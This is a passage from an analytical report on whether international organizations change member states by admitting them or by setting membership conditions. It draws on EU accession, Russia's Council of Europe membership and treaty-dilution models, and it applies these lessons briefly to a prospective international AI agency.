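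Taninchev (2015), in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Interaction, and Member State Interest Convergence*, developed the argument about organizations and tested three hypotheses about their design. The results mostly supported her theory, though one favoured an existing theory that contradicts hers. She does not claim that states must acquire a new identity to converge. Officials may pick up new ideas about what causes what, as Marta did, while their state's aims stay the same.

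The results of these studies may depend on which organizations researchers count. Roger and Rowan (2021), in *Analyzing international organizations*, note that the standard data set includes only organizations founded by a binding treaty. They collected membership records for 260 informal organizations, which rest on a non-binding agreement but have regular meetings and often a secretariat. By their account, these now make up about 40% of all international organizations.

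Roger and Rowan then repeated three earlier studies with the informal organizations included. One was Brian Greenhill's "The Company You Keep" (2010), on whether states adopt the human rights practices of their fellow members. They found that fellow members had an influence in informal organizations too, and it seemed to be larger there than in formal ones. This suggests that contact among officials matters more than legal form, at least for human rights, so an institution's founders might get much of the benefit from a nonbinding forum. The result is consistent with what Bearce and Bondanella found about unstructured organizations, because an organization without a treaty can still have committees and staff.

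### Before and after joining the European Union

Studies of pairs of states usually cannot show whether a state changed in order to get into an organization or changed once inside. EU accession makes this easier to determine, because a country applies, becomes an official candidate and joins on known dates. Candidates have the strongest incentive to please the EU and relatively little contact with its institutions, while members have constant contact and have already gained the main reward, membership itself. Chelotti and colleagues reasoned that if incentives explain convergence, a country should move towards the EU while it waits to join and drift back afterwards. If socialization explains it, most of the movement should come with membership and should last.

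The study measured each country's position with a method called Wordscores. For every year from 1971 to 2014, it took the speech given on behalf of the EU and the speech given by Russia (earlier the Soviet Union). Each word was placed on a scale between the two according to its relative frequency in each speech. Another country's score is the average position of the words its leader used. A second scale was built in the same way from the EU and American speeches. The model compares each country with itself at other times and removes changes that all countries shared in a given year.

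The table shows how far countries at each stage had moved towards the EU. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Stage | 162 countries, EU–Russia scale | 162 countries, EU–US scale | 41 European countries, EU–Russia scale | 41 European countries, EU–US scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official applicant | 0.13* | 0.09* | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Candidate | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18* |
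| Member | 0.22* | 0.20* | 0.30* | 0.38* |

The estimate for members is the largest in every column, and it held when Chelotti and colleagues measured similarity to the EU speech without using the Russian and American speeches. The estimates for applicants and candidates were less stable. After joining, members continued to move away from Russia the longer they belonged, but showed no clear movement in either direction on the American scale.

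The shifts are modest. The first figure for members, 0.22, is about half the model's typical error in predicting a single speech, so the change shows up in averages but would be hard to notice in any one leader's address. Some of the change may have come before accession. If each country is counted only in its latest category, candidates had already moved between a third and a half as far as members, although the estimates for candidates are imprecise.

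The ten countries that joined the EU in 2004 are a good test, because many people expected them to divide it. In 1995 the central and eastern European applicants had endorsed only about a quarter of the EU foreign policy declarations they were invited to join. In early 2003 several future members publicly backed the United States over Iraq, which infuriated the French president, Jacques Chirac. Yet their speeches moved closer to the EU's after they joined, even though, with membership secured, they could have kept siding with Washington. They spoke more about climate change, gender equality and development, and their attention to the EU's favourite topics roughly matched that of the six founding members only after accession.

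Chelotti and colleagues argue that governments guided by material interests would have talked more about trade and energy. But accession also gave the central and eastern European governments new work. Most had no budget for development aid when they applied, and as members they took part in EU aid policy. A prime minister who mentions development assistance may be describing what the government now does. This could be the role playing Checkel describes, or it could lead to real conviction later.

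New duties are a weaker explanation for the change in Latvia's speeches. In the 1990s, when its leaders discussed Russia, they talked mainly about the Soviet occupation and relations between the two countries. In 2004 and 2008 they talked about democracy, civil society and Russia's respect for international law in Georgia. Latvia had at least learned to present an old worry in terms of principles other members shared.

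The study's findings are limited to the EU, where socialization is most likely to show up because no other international organization has such dense institutions. But EU foreign policy runs largely on unanimity and persuasion, so that part of the EU resembles other organizations more than its single market does. The next section examines whether Europe changed states more by setting conditions or by admitting them.

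### How willing joiners can make a treaty look effective

All these studies must deal with selection bias, the error that results if states join because they are already changing. Suppose 50 states are willing to follow a rule and 50 are reluctant. Each year 90% of the willing states and 30% of the reluctant ones follow it, whether or not they have signed the treaty that contains it. If 40 willing states and 10 reluctant ones join, 78% of members and 42% of non-members will follow the rule, even though the treaty has no effect on anyone.

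| | Members that follow the rule | Outsiders that follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Willing states | 36 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
| Reluctant states | 3 of 10 | 12 of 40 |
| All states | 39 of 50 (78%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

Members do better by 36 percentage points. A researcher who did not know which states were willing would attribute the whole gap to the treaty, even though members do no better than equally willing non-members.

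Now suppose the treaty raises reluctant members' compliance from 30% to 60%. Six of the ten follow the rule instead of three, the members' overall compliance rises to 84%, and the gap grows to 42 points. Screening accounts for 36 of those points and constraining for the other 6.

The constraining effect is small in this example because the treaty admitted few states that needed constraining. If the 40 reluctant outsiders also joined and responded as the reluctant members did, another 12 states would follow the rule. This is the best statistical argument for low-bar entry. But the outsiders might not respond that way, because the reluctant states that chose to join may have been the easiest to influence.

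Studies of pairs of states face the same difficulty. A government that has just replaced a communist regime may change its UN votes and apply to join Western organizations in the same year, and states that already vote alike tend to join the same bodies. Mansfield and Pevehouse (2006), in *Democratization and International Organizations*, found evidence that between 1965 and 2000, transitions to democracy led states to join organizations, and that democratizing states were less likely to slide back if they entered an organization made up mostly of democracies. The second finding could partly reflect selection, if the governments most determined to remain democratic were the ones that joined.

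### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

Von Stein's dispute with Simmons and Hopkins shows how hard it is to separate the two effects in real data. In von Stein's data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, states that had accepted Article VIII restricted ordinary international payments in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for states that had not. In a 2000 article, Simmons had estimated that accepting Article VIII made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, after allowing for observable differences between the groups, such as economic growth and the use of IMF credit.

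von Stein noticed that the change came early. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the last four years before signing. In those years they already behaved much as signatories did. The IMF usually encouraged a country to remove its restrictions first and urged it to sign afterwards, so the signature might merely have recorded a change that had already taken place.

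She suspected that something hard to measure, such as a government's commitment to liberal economics, led states both to sign and to avoid restrictions. Her model has one equation for the decision to sign, another for restrictions among signatories, and a third for restrictions among everyone else. If a country signs when its economic circumstances made that unlikely, something unmeasured, perhaps a finance minister with strong views, must have pushed it to sign. If countries like this also impose fewer restrictions than their circumstances would predict, the model attributes the difference to the unmeasured cause rather than to the treaty.

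von Stein found that pattern among signatories. With selection taken into account, signing made a country 13 points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, and made almost no difference after that. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens, because the effort needed to qualify keeps out governments that do not intend to comply.

Simmons and Hopkins replied that the model could not produce reliable estimates. One of its variables marked the years after a country had signed, so it predicted almost perfectly whether the country was a signatory, which leaves the calculation without a proper solution even if the software reports one. The model also depended on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured causes were distributed.

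They then changed one assumption at a time. The estimated effect one year after a country's last restriction was 16 points without the correction for selection and 13 points with it (uncertainty range −4 to 29). Selection therefore explained only a small part of the difference from Simmons's earlier result. Most of the difference came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction.

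For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins used matching, which pairs each signatory with a very similar country that did not sign. They looked at 66 countries over the four years before each one signed, the year it signed and the year after, and found close matches for 42 to 47 of them. Each pair had the same record of restrictions in the first four years, and the two groups were similar in wealth, trade and openness to foreign capital, which they used as a sign of political will. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 18 percentage points in the year of signing (range −1 to 36) and by 24 points the year after (4 to 43).

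Matching deals well with von Stein's point about early change, because the two countries in each pair had behaved alike until one of them signed. But it cannot rule out that a new finance minister took office in the fourth year, signed the treaty and abolished the restrictions. The result for the year of signature is weak evidence that the treaty had an effect, since the IMF generally did not let countries sign while they still had restrictions. The following year is a fairer test, and the effect in that year is probably real, though its size is very uncertain.

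Simmons and Hopkins also reject the idea that early compliance counts against the treaty. A government that plans to sign has a reason to comply first, so the treaty may have caused some of the improvement before signing. Von Stein objects that restrictions became somewhat more common again after signing, which is odd if governments were building a reputation. She also found that future signatories had fewer restrictions than states that never signed, long before they joined.

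The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. The raw gap between signatories and others was 50 points, and even the higher matching estimate of the treaty's effect is only about half that. Neither side claims that signing changed what governments wanted. Simmons and Hopkins describe constraint without socialization, in which a government keeps its payments open because it has staked its reputation on doing so.

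### Who moved towards whom?

There is reasonably good evidence that states which share institutions converge, but weaker evidence that they do so because their aims have changed. Voting records don't show whether a government was persuaded or gave in to its partners, and a speech can reflect the speaker's new job or vocabulary rather than new aims. The EU study comes closest to showing a change in aims, because it finds that governments kept their new positions after the strongest incentive had gone. However, members still had reasons to stay on good terms with one another, and how they would act without those reasons was never tested.

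Convergence also doesn't show which state changed. An affinity score can rise from 0.4 to 0.6 because the newcomer adopted the older member's positions, because the older member adopted the newcomer's, or because both moved. Taninchev regards this as a strength of studying pairs, because she expects every member to be open to persuasion and objects to treating socialization as something that happens only to newcomers. For an institution's founders, it is a reason for caution. If a strict regulator and a lax one each moved halfway toward the other's rules, they would converge as much as if the lax one had fully adopted the strict one's rules.

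Most of the movement in the speeches came from the 2004 entrants, who took up topics that the founding members were already discussing. But member states comment on drafts of the EU's own speech, which marks one end of the scale, so some of the new members' apparent movement could be the EU moving towards them.

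## Did European institutions change states more by admitting them or by setting conditions?

After 1989, three European organizations pressed the same governments for many of the same reforms but admitted them on different terms. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) accepted new states as soon as they became independent. The Council of Europe made some candidates change their laws before joining and accepted promises from others. The European Union required every candidate to qualify first. Europe in the 1990s is the closest available comparison between low-bar entry and conditionality, although countries were not randomly assigned to the different terms.

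### Sixty-four decisions on ethnic minorities

Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, studied laws on ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania between 1991 and 1999. The minorities were mainly Russian speakers in the two Baltic states and Hungarians in the other two countries. She divided the record into 64 cases, most covering one issue under one government, and interviewed 76 officials and experts. For each case she asked whether the resulting law met international standards and what the three organizations had done to bring it about.

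In 20 cases the institutions did nothing. In 25 they relied on visits, letters, reports and public criticism, which covers both persuasion and social influence. In the other 19 they did all this and also told the government that its admission to the Council of Europe or the EU depended on the change they wanted.

| What the organizations did | Law met the standards | Law partly met them | Law did not meet them |
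|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Persuasion and social influence only | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Persuasion and social influence, plus membership conditions | 14 | 2 | 3 |

Persuasion and social influence alone succeeded fully in 8% of cases, about the same as doing nothing. They succeeded fully in 74% of cases when institutions also set membership conditions.

The comparison is slightly biased against persuasion, because the organizations intervened more often where domestic opposition was strong. The statistical model in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* allows for this. Where opposition was weak, the estimated chance of full success was 24% without any involvement and 74% with persuasion and social influence, though the second figure rests on five or fewer cases. Where opposition was strong, the chance was 3% with persuasion and social influence alone and 57% when conditions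 were added. Persuasion seems to have worked on governments that had little objection to the change. Some of Kelley's interviewees described politicians who were polite to Max van der Stoel, the OSCE's High Commissioner on National Minorities, and mocked his suggestions after he left.

Romania and Latvia received opposite treatment from the Council of Europe. When the Council's Parliamentary Assembly invited Romania to join in 1993, it asked the country to pass a law on national minorities as soon as possible. Romania joined but made little progress on the law. The Assembly's envoys complained in March 1994 that Romania had only partly kept its word, and the government replied with more promises. In January 1995 the government formalized a coalition with three nationalist parties, which ended any chance of passing the law. Parliament never passed it, although several of its provisions became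 part of other laws under a later government.

Latvia had to change its citizenship law before it could join the Council of Europe. About 700,000 of its inhabitants had no citizenship, and in June 1994 its parliament passed a law that would have let roughly 2,000 of them naturalize each year. At that rate, naturalizing everyone would have taken 350 years. The Council said it could not admit a country with such a law. Prime Minister Valdis Birkavs asked the president to send the law back, and in July parliament replaced the quota with a timetable under which different groups could apply in turn. Latvia joined the Council in 1995. For the next few years the European organizations urged it to deal with the remaining problems, such as the status of stateless children, without success. Latvia gave way in 1998, after the EU had linked the issue to accession.

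Estonia followed the same pattern. Van der Stoel had recommended citizenship for stateless children since the early 1990s without success. The EU took up the recommendation in July 1997. In December, a few days before EU leaders chose which countries to invite to negotiations, the government agreed to consider a bill. Parliament passed the bill a year later.

Kelley cannot say how conditions would have worked alone, because the organizations never used them without persuasion. Years of persuasion might also have contributed to changes that came only after the organizations set conditions, though the Estonian dates suggest this was a minor factor. Finally, Kelley counted a case as conditional only if the link to membership was explicit. Some governments in the persuasion group may have been thinking about membership anyway, which would make persuasion look more effective than it was.

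Kelley also measured laws rather than beliefs. The politicians' own explanations give little sign that they had changed their minds. An Estonian member of parliament told her that colleagues had openly said they were voting for the bill because of international pressure. None of the governments later reversed the changes, but Kelley does not treat this as evidence of conviction, because they were still waiting to join the EU and still under observation.

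Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, likewise found that EU and NATO conditions were necessary for lasting compliance in Central and Eastern European countries that had violated liberal norms. He treats socialization as reinforcement, in which a government keeps complying as long as the benefits outweigh the political damage at home. If he is right, a country may stop complying once it has joined and received its reward.

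### Persuasion in Kyiv, pressure in Bonn

The best European evidence for persuasion comes from Checkel's comparison of citizenship policy in Ukraine and Germany, for which he interviewed 85 people. In June 1993 Ukraine set up a commission to prepare its entry into the Council of Europe. Its chairman, Boris Tarasyuk, had no firm views on minority rights and asked for advice at home and abroad. The commission met in private for two years. Petro Chaliy, a former constitutional researcher who ran the presidential citizenship department, gathered officials open to European ideas. Most of those interviewed described their talks with the Council's experts as persuasion rather than bargaining, and Chaliy gave much the same account in his own articles. Ukraine adopted one of the more liberal minority policies in the former Soviet Union.

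German officials had no such gaps in their knowledge. Germany's citizenship law dated from 1913, was based on descent, and generally required immigrants to give up their old nationality. Churches, trade unions and immigrant groups cited the Council's new standards when they campaigned for dual citizenship, and activists in Berlin collected more than a million signatures. Checkel found that the campaigners mostly used the standards to support aims they already had, and that senior politicians weighed the pressure but were not convinced. Chancellor Helmut Kohl was still warning against dual citizenship in the autumn of 1997. A new government changed the law in 1999, and Checkel attributes the change mainly to a younger generation taking office.

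Two of Checkel's conditions for persuasion can explain the difference. The Ukrainians had few settled beliefs and could talk in private, while the Germans had firm beliefs and faced voters and journalists every day. He calls the two studies plausibility probes and not tests of his theory.

Ukraine did not join the Council of Europe until November 1995, so Tarasyuk and Chaliy changed their minds while their country was still an applicant. Checkel doubts that they were only trying to please the Council, because much of the learning took place before Ukraine chose closer ties with the West in mid-1994. But even on his account, they changed their minds through contact with the experts, which Ukraine had without being a member. This is a problem for advocates of low-bar entry, who have to show that the change would not happen if a state were kept out.

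Ukraine's record then got worse, and by the late 1990s the country had become a "problem child" for the Council, in Checkel's phrase. The closed political system had let a few converts write the law, but it also gave them little reason to build the offices that would carry it out. In January 1997 the Assembly rebuked Ukraine and Russia for continuing to execute prisoners, according to RFE/RL (1997). Ukraine's Constitutional Court struck down the death penalty in December 1999, after the Assembly had threatened to exclude the Ukrainian delegation.

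### Officials who arrived convinced

Senior officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, spend far more time inside an international institution than visiting diplomats do, and their job is to serve the EU rather than their home governments. If membership in a group changes people's aims, it should change theirs. "Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization", a 2005 article by Liesbet Hooghe, reports her surveys of these officials in 1996 and 2002.

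She found fairly high support for giving the EU more authority. But she traced most of it to what the officials had brought with them, including their experience in national ministries, their party loyalties and the way their own countries divided power. Officials from federal states, for example, were already used to sharing authority between levels of government. Time at the Commission explained much less of the support, so this is another case of selection bias, here among individuals.

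Hooghe's finding makes it harder to believe that a delegate who flies in four times a year will come home with new aims. It is weaker evidence about someone like Chaliy, because he was new to citizenship policy when the Council's experts met him, while senior Commission officials had usually thought about European integration for decades.

### Why the Council of Europe admitted Russia

Russia applied to join the Council of Europe in May 1992. In October 1994 a group of judges and lawyers from the Council's human rights bodies reported that Russia's legal order did not yet meet the Council's standards. The Assembly suspended the application in February 1995 because of Russia's war in Chechnya, and resumed work on it in September after concluding that Moscow was now committed to a political settlement. The fighting was still going on when members of a Council human rights commission visited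 Moscow in January 1996. They said they would support admission even though they did not consider Russia a state governed by the rule of law (Jamestown, *Council of Europe Pressures Russia on Human Rights*, 1996).

The Council's statute allows it to invite a state that is able and willing to respect human rights and the rule of law. In its formal opinion, *Russia's request for membership of the Council of Europe* (1996), the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) wrote that Russia was "clearly willing and will be able in the near future" to do so. The Assembly thus relied on a prediction for the harder requirement, ability.

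David Atkinson, a British politician and one of three members who had examined Russia's application, told the UK Parliament in January 1996 that the lawyers' report was "damning" and that Russia had not reached the Council's standards. He thought it was more likely to reach them inside than "out in the cold". He also feared that a refusal would humiliate President Boris Yeltsin and help the nationalists in that summer's presidential election. The minister who replied, Sir Nicholas Bonsor, agreed on balance but acknowledged a worry that Russia would lose its incentive to reform once it joined. Harold Elletson, who had just returned from Chechnya, objected that many Poles, Hungarians and Czechs would see admission as approval of the war.

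PACE's *Debates of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe* (1996) records other arguments for admitting Russia. Lord Finsberg said that admission would be worthwhile if it let a single citizen of Astrakhan take a case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. A Hungarian member, Mr Szalay, was not wholly convinced that Russian policy would improve, but voted yes because he thought a refusal would be catastrophic. Mr de Lipkowski of France worried that without Russia the Council might become a "human rights museum", since many of its members were waiting to join the EU. He added that the Council could suspend Russia if things went badly wrong.

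Few of these arguments depended on changing what Russia wanted. Finsberg was counting on a court to constrain Russia, Szalay was trying to avoid a disaster, and de Lipkowski wanted to keep his organization relevant. The Assembly approved Russia's application by 164 votes to 35, with 15 abstentions. Russia became the 39th member on 28 February 1996 (Jamestown, *Russia Joins Council of Europe*, 1996).

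### What Russia promised and what it did

A minister told the Irish parliament that Russia had made 20 specific commitments (Oireachtas 1996), but the Assembly's opinion lists 25 intentions, some of them vague. The table covers six that can be checked.

| Promise | Deadline | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|
| Halt executions | Day of accession | Carried out 53 in the first half of 1996; none reported after 2 August 1996 |
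| Ratify the European Convention on Human Rights | February 1997 | Ratified in May 1998; ceased to be a party in September 2022 |
| Ratify the protocol abolishing the death penalty in peacetime | February 1999 | Signed in 1997, never ratified |
| Move prisons to the justice ministry | As soon as possible | Moved them in 1998 |
| Take detention centres away from the security service, the FSB | February 1997 | Did so in 2006; passed a law in 2025 letting the FSB run them again |
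| Withdraw the 14th Army from Moldova | October 1997 | Still had troops there in 2025 |

Jamestown reported that soon after Russia joined, Yeltsin said the Strasbourg court's decisions would be "completely binding for us" but admitted that the halt to executions and the transfer of the prisons would have to wait. Some member governments were reluctant to check every condition. In February 1996 Baroness Chalker, a British minister, told the UK Parliament that her government disliked the Assembly's growing lists of conditions and expected governments to make "a broad political assessment" of compliance. She had also said that accepting Russia did not mean endorsing each point in the Assembly's opinion. Only the member governments could expel a state that broke the conditions the parliamentarians had written.

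PACE's *Honouring of the commitment entered into by Russia* (1997) condemned the 53 executions as a flagrant violation and warned that the Assembly might refuse to seat the Russian delegation if there were any more. No execution had been reported for almost six months by then, so the warning cannot have caused the halt, though it may have helped to prolong it. Hands Off Cain's *PACE Urges Russia to Abolish Death Penalty* (2007) noted that Russia was by then the only one of the Council's 46 members that had not ratified the abolition protocol.

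Russia's Constitutional Court made the halt to executions more secure. In 1999 it barred death sentences until every region had jury trials. When the last region was about to introduce them in 2009, the court extended the ban, partly because Russia had signed the protocol, so parliament's failure to ratify it mattered less. Russia would have executed about a hundred people a year at the rate of early 1996, so its promise, though reluctant, probably saved many lives.

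Access to the Strasbourg court was the other large change. Atkinson had predicted that Russian human rights groups would quickly use the right of petition, and they did. By the time Russia left the Council, the court had delivered around 3,000 judgments against it, most finding at least one violation. Anatoly Burdov, who had been exposed to radiation while working on the Chernobyl clean-up, won a case in 2002 because the state had not paid benefits that Russian courts had awarded him. After he won again in 2009, Russia passed a law to compensate people in his position.

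The government usually paid the sums the court ordered, but it rarely dealt with abuses by the security forces. In more than 200 judgments, the court held Russia responsible for killings and disappearances in Chechnya, and Russian prosecutors secured almost no convictions. In 2015, nineteen years after Yeltsin's "completely binding" commitment, Russia passed a law that allowed its Constitutional Court to declare Strasbourg judgments unenforceable.

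Russia had also promised to settle disputes with its neighbours peacefully. It fought Georgia in 2008 and annexed Crimea in 2014. The Assembly then suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights. Russia stopped attending and later withheld its payments to the Council. In 2019 the Assembly restored the delegation's rights, although Russia still held Crimea. The governments suspended Russia the day after it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia announced on 15 March that it was leaving, and the Council ended its membership the next day.

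### What outlasted Russia's membership

Critics conclude that the Council gave up its main source of influence in exchange for promises and damaged its reputation. Peter Leuprecht, its deputy secretary general, left in 1997 in protest at what he saw as a lowering of standards. Defenders reply that tens of thousands of Russians gained a court they could appeal to, and that a Russia kept outside would have attacked its neighbours anyway. The benefits were real, but they came mostly from constraining Russia rather than socializing it. There is little sign that twenty-six years of meetings changed what Russia's leaders wanted.

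Russia's departure is also a rare test of what survives when membership ends. Russia left the European convention against torture in 2025, the same year that it let the FSB run detention centres again. The moratorium on executions was still in force that year, despite calls from politicians to end it. Valery Zorkin, the president of the Constitutional Court, had warned in 2022 that dropping it would send society a bad signal. Russian judges had written the moratorium into their own case law, so its survival fits the argument that routines and rules can preserve a change after the people or incentives behind it have gone, though three years is a short test.

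We cannot know what would have happened if the Assembly had voted against admitting Russia. Some members had feared that a rejection would make Yeltsin lose the 1996 election. He won, but he might have won anyway. Making Russia wait longer might have led to a ceasefire or an earlier end to executions, or it might have changed nothing, since Russia wanted the Council's recognition much less than Latvia wanted to join the EU.

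### Hungary after accession

Hungary was among the first post-communist countries to open accession talks with the EU. It met the EU's political conditions and joined in 2004. Viktor Orbán led the government during part of the negotiations. After he returned to power in 2010, his party used a two-thirds majority in parliament to write a new constitution, extend its influence over the courts and rewrite the electoral rules.

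The EU had far weaker tools against a member than against a candidate. It can suspend a member's voting rights only if all the other governments first agree that the member has seriously and persistently breached EU values. The European Parliament started this procedure against Hungary in 2018, but Poland, which was facing the same procedure, had promised to block any finding against Hungary.

Legal action worked slowly and sometimes changed little in practice. In 2012 Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges at once. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary that November. Hungary changed the law the following year, but many of the judges did not get their leading positions back. In 2024 the same court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring an earlier judgment on asylum. The government did not comply, and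 the Commission deducted the fines from Hungary's EU funds.

The EU regained some of its leverage over Hungary by withholding money. In December 2022 the member governments froze €6.3 billion meant for Hungary, and the Commission held up larger sums under other rules. Hungary passed a judicial reform in 2023 that met some of the demands. That December the Commission unblocked about €10 billion, one day before a summit at which the EU needed Orbán not to veto membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said the reform justified the decision, while many members of the European Parliament thought Orbán had traded his veto for the money. A candidate for membership would not have had a veto. At the end of 2024 Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion because it had not met the remaining conditions in time.

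Hungary is usually cited against conditionality, because its good conduct did not last once the EU had admitted it. But it is at least as much of a problem for socialization. After Angela Merkel left office in 2021, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, was the EU's longest-serving head of government and had been attending summits for longer than any of his colleagues. If repeated contact with other leaders reliably changed a politician's aims, his should have been among the first to change.

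Across the enlargement as a whole, however, Ulrich Sedelmeier found that nearly all of the new members complied with EU law better than nearly all of the older members in the first four years after 2004. The conditions had evidently had a lasting effect, perhaps because candidates had built ministries and trained staff to apply EU rules. But the newcomers may simply have been good at the technical work of adopting directives, which is much easier for a government than accepting independent courts.

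### What carries over to an AI agency

On the European evidence, conditions changed the laws of reluctant governments far more often than persuasion did. An AI agency probably could not fully copy the EU's conditions, because the EU offered a huge market, subsidies and a place among countries that the candidates wanted to resemble. An agency that offered meetings and shared test results would have less to withhold, and a state with its own leading AI companies might not want either.

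For such a state, Russia in 1996 is a closer comparison than Latvia. Many members of the Council of Europe thought they needed Russia inside, so they had little leverage to set conditions. The founders of an AI agency would face the same difficulty with any country whose absence would make the agency look pointless.

Ukraine is a better guide to states that have not yet formed a view on AI, because their officials might be as open to expert advice as Chaliy was. The agency could advise applicants as well as members. It would then have to check whether they carried out the laws they passed, which Ukraine did not fully do.

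An AI agency would also lack two things that made the European bodies effective. First, most of what the Council of Europe achieved in Russia after 1998 depended on a court that individuals could use without their government's permission, and agencies that deal only with governments have nothing similar. Second, the European bodies could compare a citizenship law with a written standard. If a government passed a law limiting the training of dangerous AI models, outsiders would still have to find out what was happening inside its data centres.

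## What do reluctant entrants do to the institution?

Members have powers that candidates lack. Hungary's government could block decisions that other members wanted once the country had joined the European Union, and Russia could withhold its payments once it had joined the Council of Europe. A state that joins before it accepts the existing rules also gets a say in future ones. Dilution, the weakening of an institution's rules after states that want weaker rules gain that say, is the main drawback of admitting states under low entry requirements. Advocates of early admission have to show that the change in the newcomer outweighs it.

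### How 31 states settle on a rule

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom modelled this drawback in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. Each state in the model has an ideal treaty level, the strictness it most wants the common rule to have. A state with an ideal of 10 would vote to tighten a rule of 8 and to loosen a rule of 12. Changing the rule requires the votes of two-thirds of the members.

Their example has 31 states, so a change needs 21 votes. The states are ranked from least to most willing. If the rule matches the 11th state's ideal, the 20 states above it want a stricter rule but are one vote short. If it matches the 21st state's ideal, the 20 states below it want a weaker rule but are also one vote short. Every level between those two is stable because neither side has 21 votes. Where the rule settles within that range depends on where it started.

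A made-up example shows why rules lag when everyone joins at once. If the 31 ideals are the whole numbers from 1 to 31, and members tighten a weak rule one step at a time until a further step fails, the rule stops at 11, although the median state wants 16 and the keenest wants 31. If every state's ideal then rises by one each year, perhaps because scientists are learning more about the problem, the rule rises by one a year too, but never exceeds what the 11th least willing state wants.

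An ambitious founding conference would not solve this problem. If the negotiators managed to start the rule at 21, the top of the stable range, it would stay there for ten years even as every government grew steadily more willing, because the 11th state's ideal would take that long to rise from 11 to 21.

### The same states in a different order

Suppose instead that the 11 most willing states found the institution. Their ideals run from 21 to 31, a change takes 8 of their 11 votes, and they tighten the rule to 24. The next day they admit the other 20 states. The newcomers and the three least willing founders now have 23 votes for a weaker rule, but they can lower it only to 21. The founder whose ideal is 21 is then satisfied, and the remaining 20 votes are too few to lower it further. The same states with the same aims end up with a rule of 21 instead of 11 because some of them joined first.

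The founders could avoid even that loss by first admitting only 12 of the 20 outsiders, and any 12 would do. The institution would then have 23 members and need 16 votes to change the rule, but only 15 members would want a weaker one. A thirteenth newcomer would give them enough votes. The founders could admit the rest later, once some of the earlier entrants had come to accept the existing rule.

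The two-thirds requirement keeps a large founding group from tightening a weak rule and latecomers from loosening a strict one. This is the rationalist case for starting small, and it holds even if no state changes what it wants.

Unlike the model, many real institutions decide by consensus, which makes strict rules hard to weaken but also lets a single newcomer stop the others from tightening weak ones. China used this power in the Conference on Disarmament. From the late 1990s it would not let talks begin on ending the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, unless the Conference also negotiated about weapons in space, which the United States refused to do. China relaxed its position in 2003. The talks have still not begun, though later delays had other causes.

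The other difference is that states have power apart from their votes. A government with a large economy or arsenal can win a weaker rule by threatening to leave. Counting votes therefore understates the dilution that a great power would cause and probably overstates the effect of admitting a small state.

The states in the model also change whether or not they are members, whereas the socialization argument is that membership itself helps change them. Founders lose little by making a laggard wait if it would change just as fast outside the institution. If membership would have sped up the change, they lose some of that progress with each year of waiting.

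Downs, Rocke and Barsoom list several influences that earlier scholars thought made states want more cooperation, including growing trade, information about the costs of environmental damage, and changing ideas among elites. An institution might supply some of these influences. For example, a treaty secretariat can publish pollution measurements, and treaty meetings can spread ideas. But non-members can read the measurements too, so only part of the effect would depend on membership.

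### Twenty environmental agreements

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom tested their argument on 20 environmental agreements. They classed 7 as sequential and 13 as inclusive, meaning that the agreement began with nearly all the states its designers eventually hoped to have. They scored the depth of cooperation in each agreement on a five-point scale.

| | Inclusive (13) | Sequential (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean depth of cooperation | 1.62 | 3.43 |
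| Mean number of members when the study appeared in 1998 | 82 | 94 |

The sequential agreements were about twice as deep, and although they started with few members, they did not stay small. Founders in this sample therefore apparently did not have to choose between a strict rule for a few states and a weak one for many.

Coders have to judge how deep a treaty on one pollutant is compared with a treaty on another, and whether the drafters intended from the start to add members later. A few doubtful scores would not erase the gap, because the seven sequential agreements would have to lose about 13 points in total to match the inclusive average. A systematic bias would be a bigger problem, for example if coders tended to assume that treaties that turned out well had been deliberately sequenced.

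A larger problem is that an agreement's depth may explain why it started small. Few governments are ready to sign a demanding treaty in its first year, though almost any will sign a vague one. Strict agreements would then begin with few members even if the order of admission had no effect on the rules. This is the screening problem again, and 20 agreements are too few to separate the two explanations. The averages also leave out how much damage the outsiders did before they joined.

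The result may not carry over to security. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom themselves say that the sequential strategy is least suited to security institutions. When ten countries cut their pollution, the air is cleaner even if an eleventh does not. But countries that limit their weapons while a state they fear does not may end up worse off than before, and that state may see their group as an alliance against it. The founders of the ASEAN Regional Forum admitted China at the start for roughly this reason. An agreement to limit dangerous AI systems could resemble either case, depending on whether a state that held back would make the others less safe or merely contribute less to a common effort.

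### Weighing progress against dilution

The following calculation includes two effects in one inequality. The first is the effect membership might have on the newcomer, which the sequential model leaves out. The second is the newcomer's effect on the rules, which the socialization argument usually leaves out. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the result does not come from the research literature.

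Suppose a state stands at some distance from the standard that the members want. Five quantities matter:

- **a** is the yearly rate at which the distance shrinks while the state is outside.
- **b** is the yearly rate at which it shrinks once the state is inside.
- **h** is the harm that each unit of distance does to the members every year, wherever the state is.
- **d** is the additional yearly cost of dilution for each unit of distance, which the members pay only once the state is inside.
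- **r** is the discount rate, meaning how much less the members care about a cost for each year that it lies in the future.

If the distance starts at 1 and the members never admit the state, the distance after t years is e^(−at), and the harm in that year, discounted to the present, is h × e^(−(a+r)t). Adding this up over all future years gives a total harm of h/(a + r).

If the members admit the state now, the yearly cost starts higher, at h + d, but shrinks faster. The same addition gives a total of (h + d)/(b + r). Admission is the cheaper choice when

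(h + d)/(b + r) < h/(a + r).

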